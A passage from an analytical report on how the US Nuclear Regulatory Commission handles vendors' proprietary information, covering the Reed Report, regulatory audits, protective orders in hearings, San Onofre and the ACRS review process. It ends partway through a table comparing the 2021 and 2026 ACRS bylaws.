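The NRC stated in 2003 that it "rarely, if ever" had released proprietary information over the owner's objection, but it gave no figures and named no case. The dispute that came closest to such a release concerned the Reed Report, an internal General Electric (GE) study of boiling-water reactors, led by senior vice president Charles Reed and completed in 1975. The report criticized GE's own design, including its safety, although General Electric (1978) maintained that it was a product-improvement study and not a safety review.

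The NRC learned of the report by chance when two of its commissioners talked with GE officials at San Francisco airport. Two NRC employees read it at GE's Washington offices in February 1976 and found no new safety concerns, according to a later history by NRC staff. The agency did not obtain its own copy until January 1979. By then, opponents of Black Fox, a planned plant in Oklahoma, had asked to use the report to question GE's witnesses. GE gave the lawyers extracts under a protective order and gave the licensing board the whole report in confidence.

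Citizens' groups then requested the report under the Freedom of Information Act. In October 1980 the Commission decided to release it because it had concluded that the report fell outside Exemption 4 and the Act therefore required disclosure, not because the public's right to know outweighed the need for secrecy. An NRC economist had found no confidential material in the report. The four commissioners had split evenly on whether disclosure would make it harder to get similar information in future, so the requesters prevailed on that point.

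GE sued within days, and a federal court barred the release on 31 October, according to an NRC official's reply to another request (Felton, 1981). The trial judge eventually sided with the NRC, but in December 1984 the appeals court in Chicago sent the case back because the Commission had dismissed GE's claim of competitive harm in one sentence, without mentioning the company's affidavits. Judge Posner was skeptical of the claim itself, since GE dominated the market, some of the criticisms were already public, and most of the people who wanted the report were opponents of nuclear power. He added that the report would be ten years old before the NRC could decide again, so GE might already have won by delay.

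The Commission reversed itself in July 1986 and voted to keep the report secret. It wanted to encourage companies to carry out similar studies and to make sure it saw the results. Posner had given reasons to doubt that this required secrecy: the NRC can subpoena information, and a manufacturer that withholds information about safety problems hurts its chances of getting a licence. But a subpoena is less useful when nobody at the agency knows that a document exists, as with the Reed Report until the conversation at the airport, and it cannot make a company write a candid study.

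Newspapers obtained excerpts from the report in 1987 through a lawsuit between GE and the owners of the Zimmer plant in Ohio. In June, Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy sued the NRC for the whole document. GE ended the dispute by releasing the report at a press conference on 24 July, as the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (1987) records.

The NRC therefore never forced disclosure of the report. There is no known case in which the agency accepted that information was confidential, decided that the public's right to know outweighed the vendor's concern, and published over the vendor's objection. The power to publish may still have some effect, because it gives a vendor that knows about it a reason to accept a narrower confidentiality claim.

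### What the public gets instead

The NRC and the company settle most disputes by negotiation. The NRC's proposal in the Federal Register (2001) describes a series of exchanges that usually protect the truly sensitive passages and release enough for the public to follow and question the NRC's decision. For a topical report, the public can then read the vendor's non-proprietary version and the NRC's safety evaluation, which describes the method, the evidence the staff examined, and the conditions on which other applicants may use the method. The staff remove any proprietary figures quoted in the evaluation, so it can have gaps too.

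Suppose an outside engineer uses these two documents to review a new reactor vendor's code for calculating what happens when cooling water escapes. The engineer can check whether the published equations suit the problem, whether the vendor has left out an important kind of accident, and whether the staff's conditions fit the plant. But if the vendor has bracketed the graphs that compare the code with experiments, the engineer cannot measure the code's error. The staff may describe the agreement as acceptable in their evaluation without giving the numbers behind that judgement.

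Withholding a single number can prevent the public from judging how reliable a component is. Suppose the public version discloses that a valve stuck once during testing, but not how many tests the vendor ran. If there were 20 independent tests, the observed failure rate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of about 22 per cent. With 200 tests, the observed rate is 0.5 per cent and the upper limit is about 2.4 per cent. The vendor could publish the number of tests and still keep the valve's drawings secret.

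The NRC's evaluation of the Reed Report is an older example of a public account of a secret document. NRC staff wrote the evaluation in 1987, while the agency was still withholding the report. They summarised each of 25 issues that GE had identified as having some safety significance, judged its importance for safety and described what had happened since.

| Issue in the Reed Report | What the public evaluation disclosed | What an outside engineer would still need |
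|---|---|---|
| Heat margins in the core of GE's newest reactor | The reactor might have to run at as little as 80 per cent of its intended power for part of the fuel cycle. The staff saw this as an economic problem. | The calculated margins, and the tests of the models behind them |
| Tests of the pool that condenses steam after an accident | Early tests combined a full-scale section of the pool with a one-third-scale model of the reactor and the space around it. The staff later accepted the results of further tests. | The measured forces, and the method of scaling them up to a real plant |
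| Radiation damage to parts inside the reactor | Two structures were unlikely to last the 40 years of the licence. The staff expected inspections to find damage in time. | The estimated radiation doses, and the strength of the damaged metal |

The first row shows what a reader can learn from such a summary. The staff reasoned that a plant can always reduce its power to keep a safe margin, so a small margin costs money but does not endanger anyone. According to the same entry, some of GE's models lacked adequate experimental checks and might have been too optimistic. If a model overstates the margin, the operator may not know that the plant needs to reduce power. An outsider could find this weakness from the public evaluation alone, but would need the comparison between the models and the tests to find out whether it mattered in practice. The staff reported that the industry had since adopted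 better models, but the entry does not include the data.

### Do vendors mark too much?

Critics of nuclear secrecy argue, plausibly, that vendors have an incentive to mark too much as proprietary. A vendor that forgets to mark a secret may lose it for good, but one that marks too much risks little more than a request from the NRC to narrow its claim. Members of the public who suspect that a bracketed passage is harmless cannot prove it because they cannot read the passage. Requesting the document under the Freedom of Information Act can lead to years of litigation, as happened with the Reed Report. The NRC finished revising its procedures for these requests in March 2026.

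Some critics suspect the NRC of worse motives than caution. In 1987 several newspapers stated or implied that the agency had conspired with GE to hide damaging information. In 2012 Richard Perkins, an NRC engineer who had led a study of dam failures upstream of nuclear plants, complained to the agency's inspector general that officials had blacked out parts of the study to avoid embarrassment. The officials had cited security, not trade secrets, so his complaint is not evidence about vendors, but it shows that someone with full access to a document could consider its public version misleading.

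Vendors and their trade groups have argued that disclosure is the greater danger. In comments on the NRC's proposals, they warned that disclosure would damage their position in domestic and foreign markets, discourage private research and make companies less willing to report problems voluntarily. Some argued that Congress had already decided in favour of secrecy when it created Exemption 4. They also wanted the NRC to rule on a confidentiality claim before officially receiving the document, so that a company could withdraw the document if its claim failed.

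The NRC answered that its changes did not narrow the definition of proprietary information and it did not override companies' claims lightly. It refused to offer advance rulings because a document becomes subject to the Freedom of Information Act once the agency has it in the course of its work. A court had already rejected a similar scheme at the Food and Drug Administration as an attempt to get around the Act. The NRC added that deliberate obstacles to public access would weaken confidence in the agency.

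Few participants in this debate represented the people who read the redacted documents. The 2001 proposal drew six comments, from two vendors, an electricity company, two trade organisations and one individual. An earlier version, in 1992, drew one comment from a public-interest group and five from the industry and its lawyers.

Neither side has produced good evidence on how often vendors mark too much as proprietary. The NRC says it has rarely released anything over an objection, but this could be because vendors give up weak claims during negotiation or because the NRC accepts weak claims to avoid a dispute. Auditing a random sample of bracketed passages would be more informative than counting blacked-out pages, because an entire page of test data may be a legitimate secret. Independent engineers would read the passages in confidence and record how many were already public or were essential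 to the safety argument. No such audit appears to have been published.

The Reed Report's history suggests that protection can last too long. GE fought for years to keep the report secret, then published it twelve years after writing it, when Posner had already called it close to "an historical curiosity". Some design information may stay valuable for much longer, but Section 2.390 sets no date by which a vendor must renew its claim. The Atomic Energy Commission proposed time-limited protection as one option in 1973.

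## Restricted access through audits, reading rooms and protective orders

A vendor has less need to argue for withholding a document from the public if the NRC never takes a copy, as with GE's Reed Report before 1979. NRC staff now read far more internal material without taking copies, through regulatory audits, but they may not base an approval on it. The evidence for an approval has to go on the docket, where contractors, other governments and, under a protective order, the project's opponents may get access to it.

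### How a regulatory audit works

The NRC's reactor licensing office runs audits under an internal instruction called LIC-111, *Regulatory Audits*. Staff use an audit to understand or verify information in the application, or to find out what else the applicant must formally submit. An audit differs from an inspection, in which the NRC checks whether a company is obeying the rules and can cite it for violations.

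The staff first write an audit plan, which they send to the applicant and normally publish. It lists the relevant regulations, the documents the staff want to see, the reviewers who will take part, and the dates. A plan might request the calculation files behind an accident analysis and a meeting with the engineers who wrote the code. The staff can ask for more as they learn what the vendor has, and an audit of a large application can last for months.

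The vendor usually puts the documents in an electronic reading room, a password-protected website that it runs. NRC audit plans contain fairly standard terms for these sites. Each NRC employee or contractor gets a separate password and must accept the conditions of use when logging in. The site must prevent them from printing, saving or downloading anything. A vendor can also show documents to NRC staff at its offices.

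These terms give the vendor legal protection as well as practical control. The Freedom of Information Act covers only agency records. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the raw data from a privately run diabetes study were not agency records, even though the government had funded the study and had a right to obtain the data. Files that stay on a vendor's server are similar to those data. The NRC cannot release a document it never obtained, and the vendor does not have to file an affidavit to have it withheld.

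Some work is harder for the staff when they can read documents but not copy them. A reviewer who wants to run a vendor's test data through the NRC's own accident code has to ask the vendor to submit the data. When the audit ends and the vendor closes the site, a colleague who doubts the reviewer's conclusion cannot reopen the file. The vendor can also, in principle, see which documents the reviewers open most often and guess what worries them.

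The staff write a report or summary, usually within about 90 days of the audit, and place it in the NRC's public document database. The report lists the participants and the main documents they examined, and describes the subjects they discussed. If it contains proprietary details, the public gets a version without them. The staff save their safety conclusions for the safety evaluation. An outsider can therefore learn which main documents the staff examined, but rarely enough about the contents to judge whether the staff interpreted them correctly.

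### What must go on the docket

Under LIC-111, any information the staff rely on for a safety finding must be on the docket. If they find such information during an audit, the applicant can add it to the application or submit it in response to a request for additional information. The staff can also write down what they learned and ask the applicant to confirm it formally, which saves time when the fact is simple.

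Suppose a vendor uses a computer code to calculate that the metal cladding around its fuel would reach 1,120 °C in a loss-of-coolant accident. The design then appears to be 84 degrees below the NRC's limit of 1,204 °C for ordinary water-cooled reactors. The application says the code agrees well with experiments. In the reading room, however, the NRC staff find a file that compares the code with 24 tests, and in three of them the code's prediction was up to 100 degrees too low. If the accident calculation were also 100 degrees too low, the cladding would reach 1,220 °C, which is above the limit.

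The vendor may have a good explanation, for example that the three tests used pressures the reactor could never reach. But the staff cannot approve the code based on an explanation they only heard in an audit meeting. They have to send a written question, and the vendor has to submit the comparison and its explanation. The vendor can mark both as proprietary, since a document can be on the docket without being public.

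One reason for this rule is that a court may have to review the decision. Since *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), federal judges have reviewed agency decisions on the record the agency had when it decided. If the staff had relied on a file in a vendor's reading room, the NRC could not produce that file in court. The rule also makes the applicant responsible for its evidence. An applicant signs its application under oath, and NRC regulations require the information in it to be complete and accurate in all material respects. Once the plant is running, its owner has to check proposed changes against the safety analysis report, and could easily miss an assumption that appears only in an old audit file.

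Deciding what counts as relying on a document is harder, especially when the audit material is far longer than the application, as NuScale's was. Suppose a reviewer reads thirty calculation files, finds no errors, and accepts the two-page summary in the application. Formally, the finding is based on the summary, and the audit only verified it. Yet the reviewer might not have believed the summary without the files. Docketing all thirty would give a court or an opponent a fuller record, but it would also give vendors a reason to show the staff less. The NRC leaves its reviewers to judge when supporting detail becomes evidence for a finding.

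The NRC can refuse an application if the applicant does not supply the information its staff need. In March 2020 Oklo, a Californian company, applied for a combined licence to build and run the Aurora, a 1.5-megawatt reactor in Idaho. Oklo based its safety case on a "maximum credible accident", the worst accident it considered plausible. If the consequences of that accident were small enough, the company could argue that few of the reactor's parts needed to meet the strict standards for safety equipment.

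This made the choice of accident critical. If Oklo had overlooked a worse one, it might also have put equipment in the wrong safety class. The staff accepted the application for review in June 2020 and concentrated first on these basic questions, but after many exchanges they still lacked the information to answer them. The NRC denied the application on 6 January 2022, citing "significant information gaps" in Oklo's description of potential accidents and in its classification of safety systems and components.

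The NRC denied the application without prejudice, so Oklo could apply again. The agency did not find that the Aurora was unsafe or accuse Oklo of hiding trade secrets. The case is still relevant to secrecy because the applicant bears the burden of proof whatever the reason for a gap in its evidence. NRC rules allow the agency to deny an application when the applicant fails to answer its questions in time, so a vendor that withholds a test result risks being denied approval.

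### Copies, contractors and Canada

A vendor loses much of its control over a document when it moves the document from the reading room to the docket. The NRC can then make and distribute its own copies under Section 2.390(e), so the vendor can no longer decide who opens the file or when access ends. Under Section 2.390(c)(3), the vendor also can't insist on getting the document back once the document supports an official decision or has reached an advisory committee.

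Without those limits on withdrawal, a vendor could win approval for an accident code and then withdraw the test report behind it, and nobody could check the decision. The ACRS's advice would be equally hard to check if the papers it had read could be withdrawn. If a committee member criticises a fuel test and the vendor abandons its application the following week, the NRC can keep the test report. The report does not become public as a result, but NRC staff can consult it if the vendor returns with a similar fuel.

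Under 10 CFR 2.390(b)(6), the NRC can give contractors and officials of other government bodies access under a protective agreement before it rules on the vendor's request to withhold the material. A national laboratory can therefore start checking a code while the NRC is still deciding whether to withhold the code's coefficients. The agreement matters because the Trade Secrets Act makes unauthorized disclosure a crime for federal employees but does not generally cover contractors. A typical agreement lets the reader use the material only for the assigned task and forbids sharing it.

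Sharing with a foreign regulator depends more on the vendor's cooperation. In August 2019, the NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission signed a memorandum to work together on advanced reactors. A main subject of that work has been the BWRX-300, a 300-megawatt boiling-water reactor from GE Vernova Hitachi. Ontario Power Generation is building the first one at Darlington, near Toronto, and the Tennessee Valley Authority wants to build another at Clinch River in Tennessee. Both regulators therefore need to understand the same proprietary methods, such as how the vendor calculates the pressure in the containment building after a pipe breaks.

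With the vendor's consent, staff of the two agencies can read the same protected reports, compare their questions and write joint assessments. The vendor answers a question once instead of twice, and each regulator can check whether the other noticed something it missed. Neither has to accept the other's conclusions. Canada licensed construction at Darlington in April 2025 under its own law, and that decision does not oblige the NRC to approve Clinch River.

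Secrecy law also differs between the two countries. Canada's Access to Information Act requires officials to refuse requests for a third party's trade secrets, whereas the NRC has discretion to release them. The Act allows disclosure of other confidential business information in the interest of public health or safety. A vendor that agrees to sharing must consider both systems and comply with American export controls on nuclear technology.

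### Opponents in a hearing

People who want to challenge an application have a harder time getting access. They start with the public version and must file contentions to request a hearing. Contentions are specific objections supported by facts or expert opinion, and each must show a genuine dispute with the applicant on a point that matters to the NRC's decision. That is difficult when the applicant has blacked out the relevant numbers, so the NRC lets potential parties request sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information (SUNSI), which includes proprietary information, before they file.

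The NRC's *SMR, LLC; Pioneer Units 1 and 2; Phased Construction Permit Application* (2026) contains an order with the full procedure. SMR, LLC belongs to Holtec International and wants to build two SMR-300 reactors at the Palisades site in Covert, Michigan. It filed the first part of its application on 31 December 2025. The NRC's notice, published on 27 February 2026, set the following target dates.

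| Day | Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 February | The NRC publishes the notice. |
| 10 | 9 March | Requests for access are due. |
| 20 | 19 March | NRC staff decide whether the requester qualifies. |
| 25 | 24 March | Last day to challenge the staff's decision. |
| 40 | 8 April | Staff finish preparing the documents and ask a judge for a protective order. |
| 60 | 28 April | Hearing requests are due, with every contention that does not depend on withheld material. |

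A requester has to pass two tests, the first of which is about standing, the right to take part in the case. The requester must describe a personal interest that the project could harm, and the staff decide whether there is a reasonable basis to believe the requester is likely to establish standing. In cases about building or operating a reactor, the NRC generally presumes standing for people who live within about 50 miles of the site. A nuclear engineer in another state who is only curious about the design would fail this test.

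The second test is need. The requester must explain why the public version is not enough to support a sufficiently specific contention. "We need the full report to check its safety" would probably not satisfy the staff. A better request might point out that the public version gives the predicted settlement of a foundation but omits the soil stiffness used to calculate it, which an expert needs to check the prediction. The requester has to make this argument without seeing the deleted passage, so the labels vendors put beside their deletions can help.

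Ten days is little time to find an expert, read an application and identify the important gaps. An opponent who followed the Pioneer project closely had a small head start, since the NRC had announced on 22 January that it had received the application. Anyone who asks after the tenth day has to show good cause and explain why they could not have asked earlier.

The NRC staff make the first decision on access, although they often oppose the requester's contentions later in the case. A requester they turn down has five days to appeal to the presiding officer, usually a licensing board, or to another judge if there is no presiding officer yet. If the staff grant access, a party that the release would harm, such as the vendor, also has five days to object, but it cannot veto the release.

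If the request succeeds, each reader may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement or affidavit under the protective order. Such orders commonly allow readers to use the information only in the case, specify how to store it, and require them to return or destroy their copies at the end. An expert who signs can use a secret coefficient in testimony to the board, but cannot publish it in a journal or mention it at a press conference.

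Opponents get access three days after the judge issues the order and have 25 more days to file contentions based on what they find. If the judge ruled on day 45, an opponent would get the documents on day 48 and have to file by day 73. The applicant and staff would answer by day 98, and the opponent would reply by day 105. Opponents may use the general deadline on day 60 if that is later, which helps only those who receive the documents before day 35.

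The Pioneer notice also shows how a phased application can limit what opponents may usefully request. The first part covers environmental effects and a limited work authorisation, which would let SMR begin certain early construction work. SMR plans to file the second part within 18 months of the first. A hearing on the first part concerns only the issues under review at that stage, so opponents would have to wait to request the reactor's accident codes.

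Once a board admits a contention, opponents may get more than the docketed application. NRC rules then require each party to disclose the relevant documents it holds and list those it is withholding. A calculation that the staff saw only in the vendor's reading room could become available this way. When someone offers protected information as evidence, the board can close that part of the hearing. If the Commission later decides that the information should be public, Section 2.390(b)(6) requires the NRC to release the transcript of the closed session too.

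The NRC still attaches these orders to its hearing notices. In May 2026 it included one in a notice in the Federal Register (2026) about a research reactor that the University of Illinois wants to build on its campus.

### The new hearing schedule

Congress and the president have pressed the NRC to finish hearings sooner. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 requires the agency to complete hearings on certain combined licence applications within two years of docketing. Executive Order 14300 calls for a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months. In March 2026 the NRC proposed to complete most contested cases in 8 to 14 months (*Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings*, 2026).

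Evidentiary hearings had generally waited until the staff finished their review. Under the proposal, they would begin as soon as practicable after a board admitted a contention. Opponents would have to present more of their evidence in their first filings, and all parties would have to disclose less to one another. The NRC also proposed a date after which a new contention would have to meet the stricter standard for reopening a closed record. That could affect opponents who learn of a problem late, for example from the vendor's answer to a question raised during an audit.

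Industry lawyers had wanted changes of this kind. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) called the existing process formalistic, lengthy and costly, and argued that its problems were often unrelated to any material safety or environmental issue. Pillsbury, another law firm, highlighted a proposal to rule on standing separately from whether to admit a contention, which the NRC hoped would save effort.

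The proposal is now a final rule. It took effect on 3 December 2026 and applies to hearing opportunities that open on or after that date, so the first part of the Pioneer application remains under the old procedure. According to Gayed (2026), in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, the NRC dropped the separate ruling on standing and the demand for more evidence at the start. It also added 10 to 20 days to several of the deadlines for decisions. The final rule has three tracks:

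| Track | Typical case | Time to request a hearing | Target for completion after the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A new reactor that does not use an approved design | 60 days | 262 days |
| Focused | Most licence renewals and amendments | 45 days | 217 days |
| Expedited | Some small increases in a plant's power | 30 days | 147 to 162 days |

The NRC expects to complete most cases under its contested hearing rule in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The rule ends the staff's duty to compile a hearing file and generally excludes internal text and voice messages from the documents that parties must disclose. It does not change the safety standards for a licence or, according to Gayed, make contentions harder to admit.

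The shorter schedule is hard to meet when opponents use the procedure for reading withheld material. The 262 days appear to consist of 60 days to request a hearing, 25 for answers, 7 for a reply, 35 for the board's ruling and 135 for the hearing and initial decision. On the Pioneer schedule, an opponent's reply on a contention based on SUNSI comes 60 days after the judge's protective order. The ruling and the hearing bring the total to 230 days after the order. For the case to finish within 262 days, the judge would have to issue the order by day 32, but the staff have until day 40 to ask for it.

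In a Focused case, where the board has 30 days to rule and 110 to decide, the order would have to come by day 17. Under the Pioneer schedule, the staff has until day 20 just to decide whether a requester qualifies. If the NRC keeps that schedule for access, boards will often have to extend the hearing, which they may do only in "extraordinary circumstances", or give opponents less time. Shortening the staff's steps would be better, because the time an expert needs to understand an accident code does not depend on the NRC's deadlines.

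Earlier hearings let opponents raise a problem while the vendor can still change the design cheaply. But opponents may have to argue their case before the staff publish the safety evaluation or the audit report, and before the vendor answers the staff's remaining questions. Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom* predicts that the deadlines will demand more effort early in a case. That is easier for a large company with its own engineers than for a local group that has to find an expert and then get that expert access.

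Few cases get this far. Gayed reports that the NRC expects hearing requests in about 15 proceedings a year. It expects to grant the requests in about 60 per cent of those proceedings, and expects about a third to reach an evidentiary hearing.

### San Onofre

A dispute over the San Onofre plant in southern California shows what an opponent's expert can do with protected documents. On 31 January 2012 the plant's operator, Southern California Edison, shut down Unit 3 after a tube leaked in one of its steam generators. These are large heat exchangers in which thousands of thin tubes carry hot, radioactive water from the reactor and boil a separate supply of water around them. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had built the generators, and Edison had installed them about a year earlier.

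Tubes in Unit 3 had vibrated and worn against their neighbours, and eight failed pressure tests. Unit 2's nearly identical generators had much less wear of this kind. An NRC inspection team reported in July that Mitsubishi's computer code had seriously underestimated how fast steam and water would flow among the tubes. Outsiders normally cannot check proprietary calculations like this one.

In March 2012 the NRC issued a letter confirming that Edison would not restart either unit until the agency was satisfied. In October Edison proposed running Unit 2 at 70 per cent power for five months and then inspecting it again. It supported the plan with technical assessments from several companies, including AREVA and Westinghouse. The public copies omitted proprietary passages.

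Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that the restart would in effect amend the plant's licence, and that the public therefore had a right to a hearing. In November the Commission sent that question to a licensing board. The group wanted its expert, the British consulting engineer John Large, to see the complete assessments, and he studied proprietary versions under a protective order.

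In his evidence to the board, Large compared the companies' assessments to test whether Edison understood the problem well enough to predict how the tubes would behave. He argued that the companies disagreed about what had caused the wear in Unit 2. If the cause was uncertain, he reasoned, nobody could be confident that running at lower power would prevent more damage, and the five months of operation would amount to an experiment. That also mattered legally, because NRC rules require a licence amendment for some tests that a plant's safety analysis does not describe.

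Edison replied that 70 per cent power gave a large safety margin and that it was following its existing licence. The NRC staff agreed that the letter had not started a licence amendment, but they had their own doubts about the plan. In December they asked the company to show that the tubes would be safe at full power, as the licence seemed to require, or to explain why it did not have to. That question was public, so readers without access to the secret reports could understand a central weakness in Edison's position.

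Some of Mitsubishi's own analysis also became public. In February 2013 Senator Barbara Boxer and Representative Edward Markey wrote to the NRC about a confidential Mitsubishi report on the causes of the damage. The NRC released a redacted version in March. It showed that the designers had considered changes to reduce the risk of damage from very dry steam but rejected them because of their drawbacks.

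The board sided with Friends of the Earth on 13 May 2013. It found that the restart would let Edison operate without being able to meet all the technical conditions of its licence, would go beyond what the licence allowed, and would be the kind of test that needs a licence amendment. Large's evidence supported the last point, but so did Edison's own plan to run for a limited time and then look for damage. It is therefore impossible to tell how much the protected documents changed the result.

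No one tested Large's technical conclusions at a full hearing, either. Edison announced on 7 June that it would close both reactors permanently, and in December the Commission vacated the board's decision because the case was moot.

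## How the Advisory Committee reviews proprietary designs

Members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) get access to protected documents as part of the job, while opponents of a reactor have to argue for it, often within days. The committee gives its advice in published letters. Congress made publication mandatory in 1957, after the government withheld the committee's doubts about one reactor from the public.

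### Fermi 1

The committee dates from 1953, when the Atomic Energy Commission was in charge of reactor safety. In early 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of electricity companies and manufacturers led by Detroit Edison, applied to build Fermi 1 at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 30 miles from Detroit. The reactor would be a fast breeder, cooled by liquid sodium and designed to make more fuel than it used. Engineers had little experience with such reactors. A small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted in November 1955, and nobody could yet fully explain its unstable behaviour.

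In June 1956 the committee told the Atomic Energy Commission that it lacked enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. The agency did not publish the committee's report. Commissioner Thomas Murray mentioned it to a congressional committee, and Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, asked for a copy. The agency asked him to treat it as "administratively confidential", so he sent it back. On 4 August the agency issued a construction permit, leaving the safety questions for the company to answer before it could operate the plant. Three trade unions challenged the permit and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961.

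The agency's own expert reviewers had seen the design and reported their doubts to the agency, which could then go ahead without telling the public about those doubts. This secrecy had nothing to do with trade secrets.

Congress responded in the Price-Anderson Act of September 1957, a law best known for limiting what nuclear companies must pay after an accident. The Act gave the committee a permanent legal basis and required it to review every application for a power reactor licence. Its report must be "made part of the record of the application and available to the public", except for information with a security classification.

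That exception does not mention trade secrets. If the committee put a vendor's secret numerical test results in a licensing report, its duty to publish would conflict with the vendor's claim to confidentiality. The committee therefore has a strong reason to leave the numbers out and describe the problem in words.

ACRS's *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), a letter dated 5 November, is an early report under the amended Act on a test reactor of up to 60 megawatts near Sandusky, Ohio. The committee also reviewed Fermi 1 again. ACRS's *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) covers a request to run the reactor at up to 1 megawatt of heat, and ACRS's *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) covers preparations to restart it after some of its fuel melted on 5 October 1966. The 1969 letter gives the dates of the meetings, names the organisations that took part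 and lists the documents the committee used.

### From the documents to a letter

ACRS's current procedure is in its *Bylaws* (2026), which the committee approved on 6 March. Members must receive adequate documents in good time, unless the chairman agrees to an exception for an urgent item. Members read the proprietary versions of the vendor's reports. They count as federal employees while they serve, so the Trade Secrets Act applies to them. The committee can also hire consultants under contracts that set out their duties.

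A subcommittee does the preparatory work of collecting and analysing the information, and it needs only two members to meet. At the end of a meeting, the subcommittee's chairman hears from the members present and then recommends whether the full committee should write a letter. The subcommittee usually drafts the letter, but it cannot send advice to the Commission or the NRC staff on its own.

The full committee normally meets every month except January and August. More than half of the current members must be present, and a member with a conflict of interest stays out of the deliberations. The committee prepares its letter in public session unless an exemption applies. A member who disagrees must first make a serious effort to persuade the others. If that fails, the member has until the Wednesday after the meeting to write additional comments. Colleagues may endorse these comments, and staff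 attach them to the letter.

The committee can also decide that a matter does not need a letter. A member who thinks this leaves a safety problem unaddressed may personally write to the Commission or the NRC staff, but may not use the committee's resources to prepare the technical content. The committee may decide against letters more often in the future, since a rule described in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) would focus its work on novel and safety-significant issues.

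Members often say more in a meeting than the committee later adopts. At the start of NRC's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2026), held on 8 July, chairman Gregory Halnon reminded listeners that the committee speaks only through its published letters and that members' remarks are their own opinions. The committee was reviewing a large proposal to rewrite the reactor licensing rules. Halnon limited public comments on the proposal to 90 minutes, with at most three minutes per speaker, so that the committee could then write its letter. The agenda that day set aside no time for public comments on the letter itself.

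### How a session closes

The Federal Advisory Committee Act takes its grounds for closing a meeting from the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976. One of them, 5 U.S.C. 552b(c)(4), covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government got from someone else, in almost the same words as Exemption 4. If a fuel measurement qualifies for withholding under Section 2.390, the committee will normally have grounds to close the part of a meeting about it. The Sunshine Act also allows an agency to keep a meeting open when it finds that the public interest requires doing so.

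The exemption covers a vendor's secrets but not criticism of its design. A member who thinks a valve needs more tests can usually explain why in open session, unless the explanation would reveal a protected result.

The public first learns from the agenda that part of a meeting may be closed. NRC's *664th Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2019), published on 29 April for a meeting on 5 to 7 June, set aside four and a quarter hours for several chapters of NuScale's application and a study of earthquake risk. The NRC warned that part of this session might be closed to protect proprietary information, and cited the legal ground. The committee normally drafts its letters in public, but the NRC gave the same warning for every session on preparing them. Those sessions and other committee business took up almost 16 hours of the agenda.

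An outsider can attend a closed session only if an existing agreement gives them access to the information discussed. NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards; Procedures for Meetings* (2017) asks such a person to notify the committee's designated federal officer, the government employee who must attend the meeting and make sure it follows the law, at least five working days ahead. The person must tell the officer the agreement's date, what material and projects it covers, and who signed it, and must provide a copy before the session. An agreement about one vendor's fuel does not allow anyone to attend a discussion of another vendor's fuel. PolicyRisk's *NRC ACRS Announces 2025 Meeting Procedures and Flexibility* indicates that the NRC has since reissued these procedures.

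In practice, the chairman ends the open part of the meeting, staff disconnect the public phone or video line, and the NRC and the vendor check that everyone still present is allowed to hear the proprietary material. The public may record only the open part.

### What a transcript preserves

NRC's *660th Meeting, Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), Open Session* (2019) records the first day of the meeting, 6 February. Chairman Peter Riccardella announced at the start that parts of the discussion of two NuScale chapters might be closed to the public, and that the session on AURORA-B, a computer code that simulates loss-of-coolant accidents, would be closed entirely. The transcript shows that the committee reviewed AURORA-B that day, but not what members asked.

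The need to protect commercial information also affected the open part. Committee member Joy Rempe asked whether the reactor company X-energy planned to apply within a year. John Segala of the NRC staff declined to answer because the information was proprietary. Rempe then asked whether any company was about to apply. Segala could answer that without revealing which company it was, and he said the staff expected an application within the next year or so.

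Rempe also asked how a trial of a new licensing method on one of Oklo's reactors had gone. The staff had prepared a redacted report on the trial but were not sure it was public yet. Bill Reckley, another NRC official, preferred to wait, though he was willing to discuss the general question of whether very small reactors would need different guidance. The committee could obtain the report later, but members lost a chance to question the staff about it in public.

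Shortly after the exchange about X-energy, Riccardella stopped the meeting because nobody had opened the public phone line. Anyone who had dialled in had missed that exchange and the chairman's announcement about closed sessions, though both are in the transcript.

When the committee closes part of a session, the public can still see the agenda, the legal reason for closing, the transcript and slides from the open part, minutes without the protected details, and the final letter. The letter is the most important because it contains the committee's judgement. That judgement may rest on an argument made in the closed part, which outside readers cannot follow step by step.

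### The vendor's check of a draft letter

Members who have studied protected documents can easily include a secret figure in a letter by accident. The chairman of the subcommittee can therefore ask for a proprietary review, in which the NRC staff, the vendor or both read the draft before the committee issues it. The 2026 bylaws limit this review to finding proprietary or sensitive information and checking facts, and expressly exclude comments on the substance of the draft.

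A correction of fact can be hard to distinguish from an argument about substance. Suppose a draft letter says, "The code underestimated the fuel temperature by up to 100 degrees in three tests." The vendor can fairly ask the committee to remove the figure if it is a trade secret. The committee could then write that the code underestimated the temperature in some tests, which keeps the criticism but makes the seriousness of the error harder to judge. The vendor might also object that the three tests used pressures the reactor could never reach. That may be true, but it is also the vendor's defence of its code, and the committee might already have considered and rejected it.

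ACRS members decide the final text. But the review lets the vendor see criticism of its product before opponents of the project do, and the bylaws do not require the committee to publish a list of the changes the vendor requested. Publishing that list, with any secret figures removed, would let readers see whether the vendor had kept to its role.

### What changed between 2021 and 2026

The check on drafts was narrower under ACRS's *Bylaws* (2021), which the committee approved that July. The two versions also differ in how much preparatory work takes place in public.

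| Subject | ACRS, July 2021 | ACRS, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subcommittee meetings | The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply, but subcommittees follow it "whenever possible". | The Act does not apply. Subcommittees generally follow the NRC's policy on public meetings and announce their meetings on an NRC website. |
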